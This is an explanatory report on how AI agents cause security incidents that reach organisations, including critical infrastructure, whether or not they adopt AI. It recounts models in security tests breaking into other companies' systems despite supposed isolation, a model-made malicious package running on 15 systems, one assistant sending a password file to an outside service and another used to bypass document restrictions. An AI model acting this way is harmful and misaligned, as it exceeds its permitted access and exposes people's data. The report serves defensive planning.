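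Nobody knows how many such incidents there have been. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of security breaches. That number is too vague to rely on because it may include failed attempts and trivial violations of a website's rules.

### Exposure to other people's AI

A power plant that adopts AI largely determines its own exposure, since it decides how many hours to run the system. In these accidents, exposure depends on how many agents other people run. Suppose one run in 100 million ends in a break-in somewhere. A developer that runs agents five billion times would cause about 50 break-ins, and a waterworks that doesn't use AI could be among the victims. The waterworks can reduce its share of the risk by securing its network, but it has no control over the number of runs.

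Anthropic's review found a much higher rate, about one breached organisation per 47,000 sessions. But these sessions were security tests in which models were told to hack something, so the rate for ordinary office work should be far lower.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, uses this distinction in a larger argument about competition. Brian Jackson thinks that firms and countries should judge AI by the benefits that remain after subtracting losses from accidents, including accidents that start with somebody else's AI. A late adopter may then do better than an early one if it is good at containing damage. By the same reasoning, an organisation that never adopts AI gives up all the benefits but avoids only some of the losses.

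### Suppliers and shared software

An agent can break directly into a system only if it can reach that system, but harm can also come through a supplier. A hospital that bought software from WorkOS could have had its employees' contact details stolen in October without any agent touching the hospital's own network. In one of Anthropic's accidents, a malicious software package made by a model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency.

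Shared software can also disrupt organisations without an accident. In October, security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and the Australian government took several websites offline to repair them. The researchers were doing useful work, but the departments still had to interrupt their services because of other people's AI, whether or not they used any themselves.

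Such interruptions may become more common. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, which is partly for critical infrastructure operators, advises boards to tolerate brief outages of internet-facing services so that staff can repair flaws faster. It warns that some repairs will be faulty. Tolerating outages is reasonable for a customer website, but a power station can't restart its controllers every time somebody finds a flaw.

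### Staff who use unapproved tools

Employees can bring AI into an organisation that has officially rejected it. Esnaashari and colleagues found a gap between personal use and official adoption, but it measures this only roughly, because an employer may allow a tool without formally adopting it.

The evidence from health care is more direct. Wolters Kluwer surveyed more than 500 health care workers and administrators and reported in January 2026 that about 40% had come across unapproved AI tools at work and nearly a fifth had used one. The company sells clinical software and would like hospitals to buy approved tools instead, so it has an interest in the finding. But NHS England had already warned in June 2025 that doctors were widely using transcription tools that did not meet its standards. There seems to be no comparable survey of control room workers.

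TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* describes two security lapses involving AI assistants. At one company, an engineer asked an AI coding assistant to check changes to a program. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant sent a file containing company passwords to an outside AI service. At another company, an employee used an assistant to get round a restriction on internal documents. The cases come from NordLayer, which sells network security, and TechRadar reports no resulting theft.

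At least the second assistant seems to have had the company's approval, since it had an official connection to company systems. A utility that bans unapproved tools therefore still has to control what approved assistants can read, especially if engineers keep the passwords for plant equipment on the same computers as their other work.

### Whether separate networks limited the damage

These accidents strongly suggest that an organisation can't stay safe from AI by not adopting it. They are much weaker evidence that AI agents will soon cause blackouts or poison water supplies. The known victims lost data and spent time on investigations and repairs. None of the reports describes an agent taking control of a pump, a power station or a weapon.

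Separation may be one reason. The Medicare agent got into a statistics portal that held no patient records, and WorkOS said its intrusion was confined to sales and support systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) has more direct evidence about infrastructure. It reported in April that, without an expert's help, a powerful model often failed to get past a barrier between office computers and operational technology. This supports the old practice of keeping plant equipment on its own network.

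The other possible reason is that the agents weren't looking for equipment to control. The Medicare agent was searching for spending figures, and controlling a water pump wouldn't have helped it find them. So the lack of damage to power stations in these cases doesn't prove that their barriers would have kept the agents out.

Some attackers seek out such targets deliberately. In August, hackers linked to China used up to eight AI agents against the Taiwanese government, took more than 2,500 personnel records, and then extended the attack to energy companies and the nuclear safety agency, according to Trowers & Hamlins. The firm doesn't say that the hackers reached any plant controls, but the attack shows that AI agents can help attackers get as far as the organisations that run and supervise critical infrastructure.

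The developers' experience also shows the risk of relying on isolation. OpenAI thought its test environment was highly isolated, and Anthropic thought its models were offline. Both had more expertise in AI than almost any water company. An operator who believes a plant network has no outside connection should test whether that is still true, particularly if suppliers have installed devices since the last check.

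### Whether defenders can do without AI

Some officials think organisations need AI to defend themselves against AI. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) says AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack. The Five Eyes are the intelligence partners Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. According to Head Topics, Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time from discovery to attack had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. An annex to a government advisory, summarised in Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*, says it is falling from days to hours. The starting points are too far apart for both to measure the same thing, but by either estimate a company that patches its software once a month will be too slow.

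AI can help with those repairs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites Mozilla, whose engineers used Anthropic's Claude Mythos to find 271 flaws that they fixed in a single release of the Firefox browser. Mozilla said the model found familiar kinds of flaws much faster, but no new kinds.

This is good evidence that software makers should use AI to check their code, but weaker evidence that a waterworks has to. Everyone who updated Firefox benefited from Mozilla's work, including people who refuse to use AI. Suppliers of old industrial controllers, however, may no longer provide updates. If users can't install fixes, finding flaws faster won't help them much, and isolating or replacing the equipment is more useful.

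Most of the Five Eyes agencies' advice also requires no AI. According to Cyber Daily, the agencies tell organisations to remove unnecessary connections, isolate systems that don't need to be exposed, repair flaws quickly, replace old equipment, limit access and practise their response to an attack. In the Medicare case, Services Australia could have saved more than a day by reading its mailbox sooner, and the government could have saved another week by passing the warning on.

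Defensive AI also creates risks. ARTEX was a security tool, meant to find weaknesses before criminals did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were measuring their models' hacking ability when those models broke into other companies. Developers need these tests to learn what their models can do, but in 2026 the tests caused many of the accidents described here.

A utility can still get much of the defensive benefit of AI without giving an agent access to its plant. It can require suppliers to use AI to check their products, or let a model search a copy of the utility's code on a computer with no outside connection. The Australian advisory likewise tells government bodies to adopt AI for cyber defence and to replace or isolate their old systems.
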